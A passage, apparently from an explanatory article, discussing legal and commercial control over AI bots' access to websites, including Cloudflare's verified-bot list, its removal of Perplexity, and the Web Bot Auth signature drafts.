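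The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, sees no easy answer to such conflicts. Sites need the power to turn away hostile visitors, but he expects them to claim more power than they need. If every site could use its terms to make its refusal legally binding, people would have to check those terms before ordinary browsing or risk liability.

The companies that control bots' access to websites gain power. Cloudflare sets the default, decides which bots count as verified, and handles the payments. Its decision to remove Perplexity from its verified list affected sites across a fifth of the web, and most of their owners had no part in it. Employees of Cloudflare, Google and Amazon also helped write the Web Bot Auth drafts, and all three companies have a commercial stake in which agents get through. The open standard limits this power somewhat, because any site can check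 a signature without Cloudflare. But the owner of a small site learns very little from an unknown operator's signature, so most owners will probably keep relying on a large company's list.
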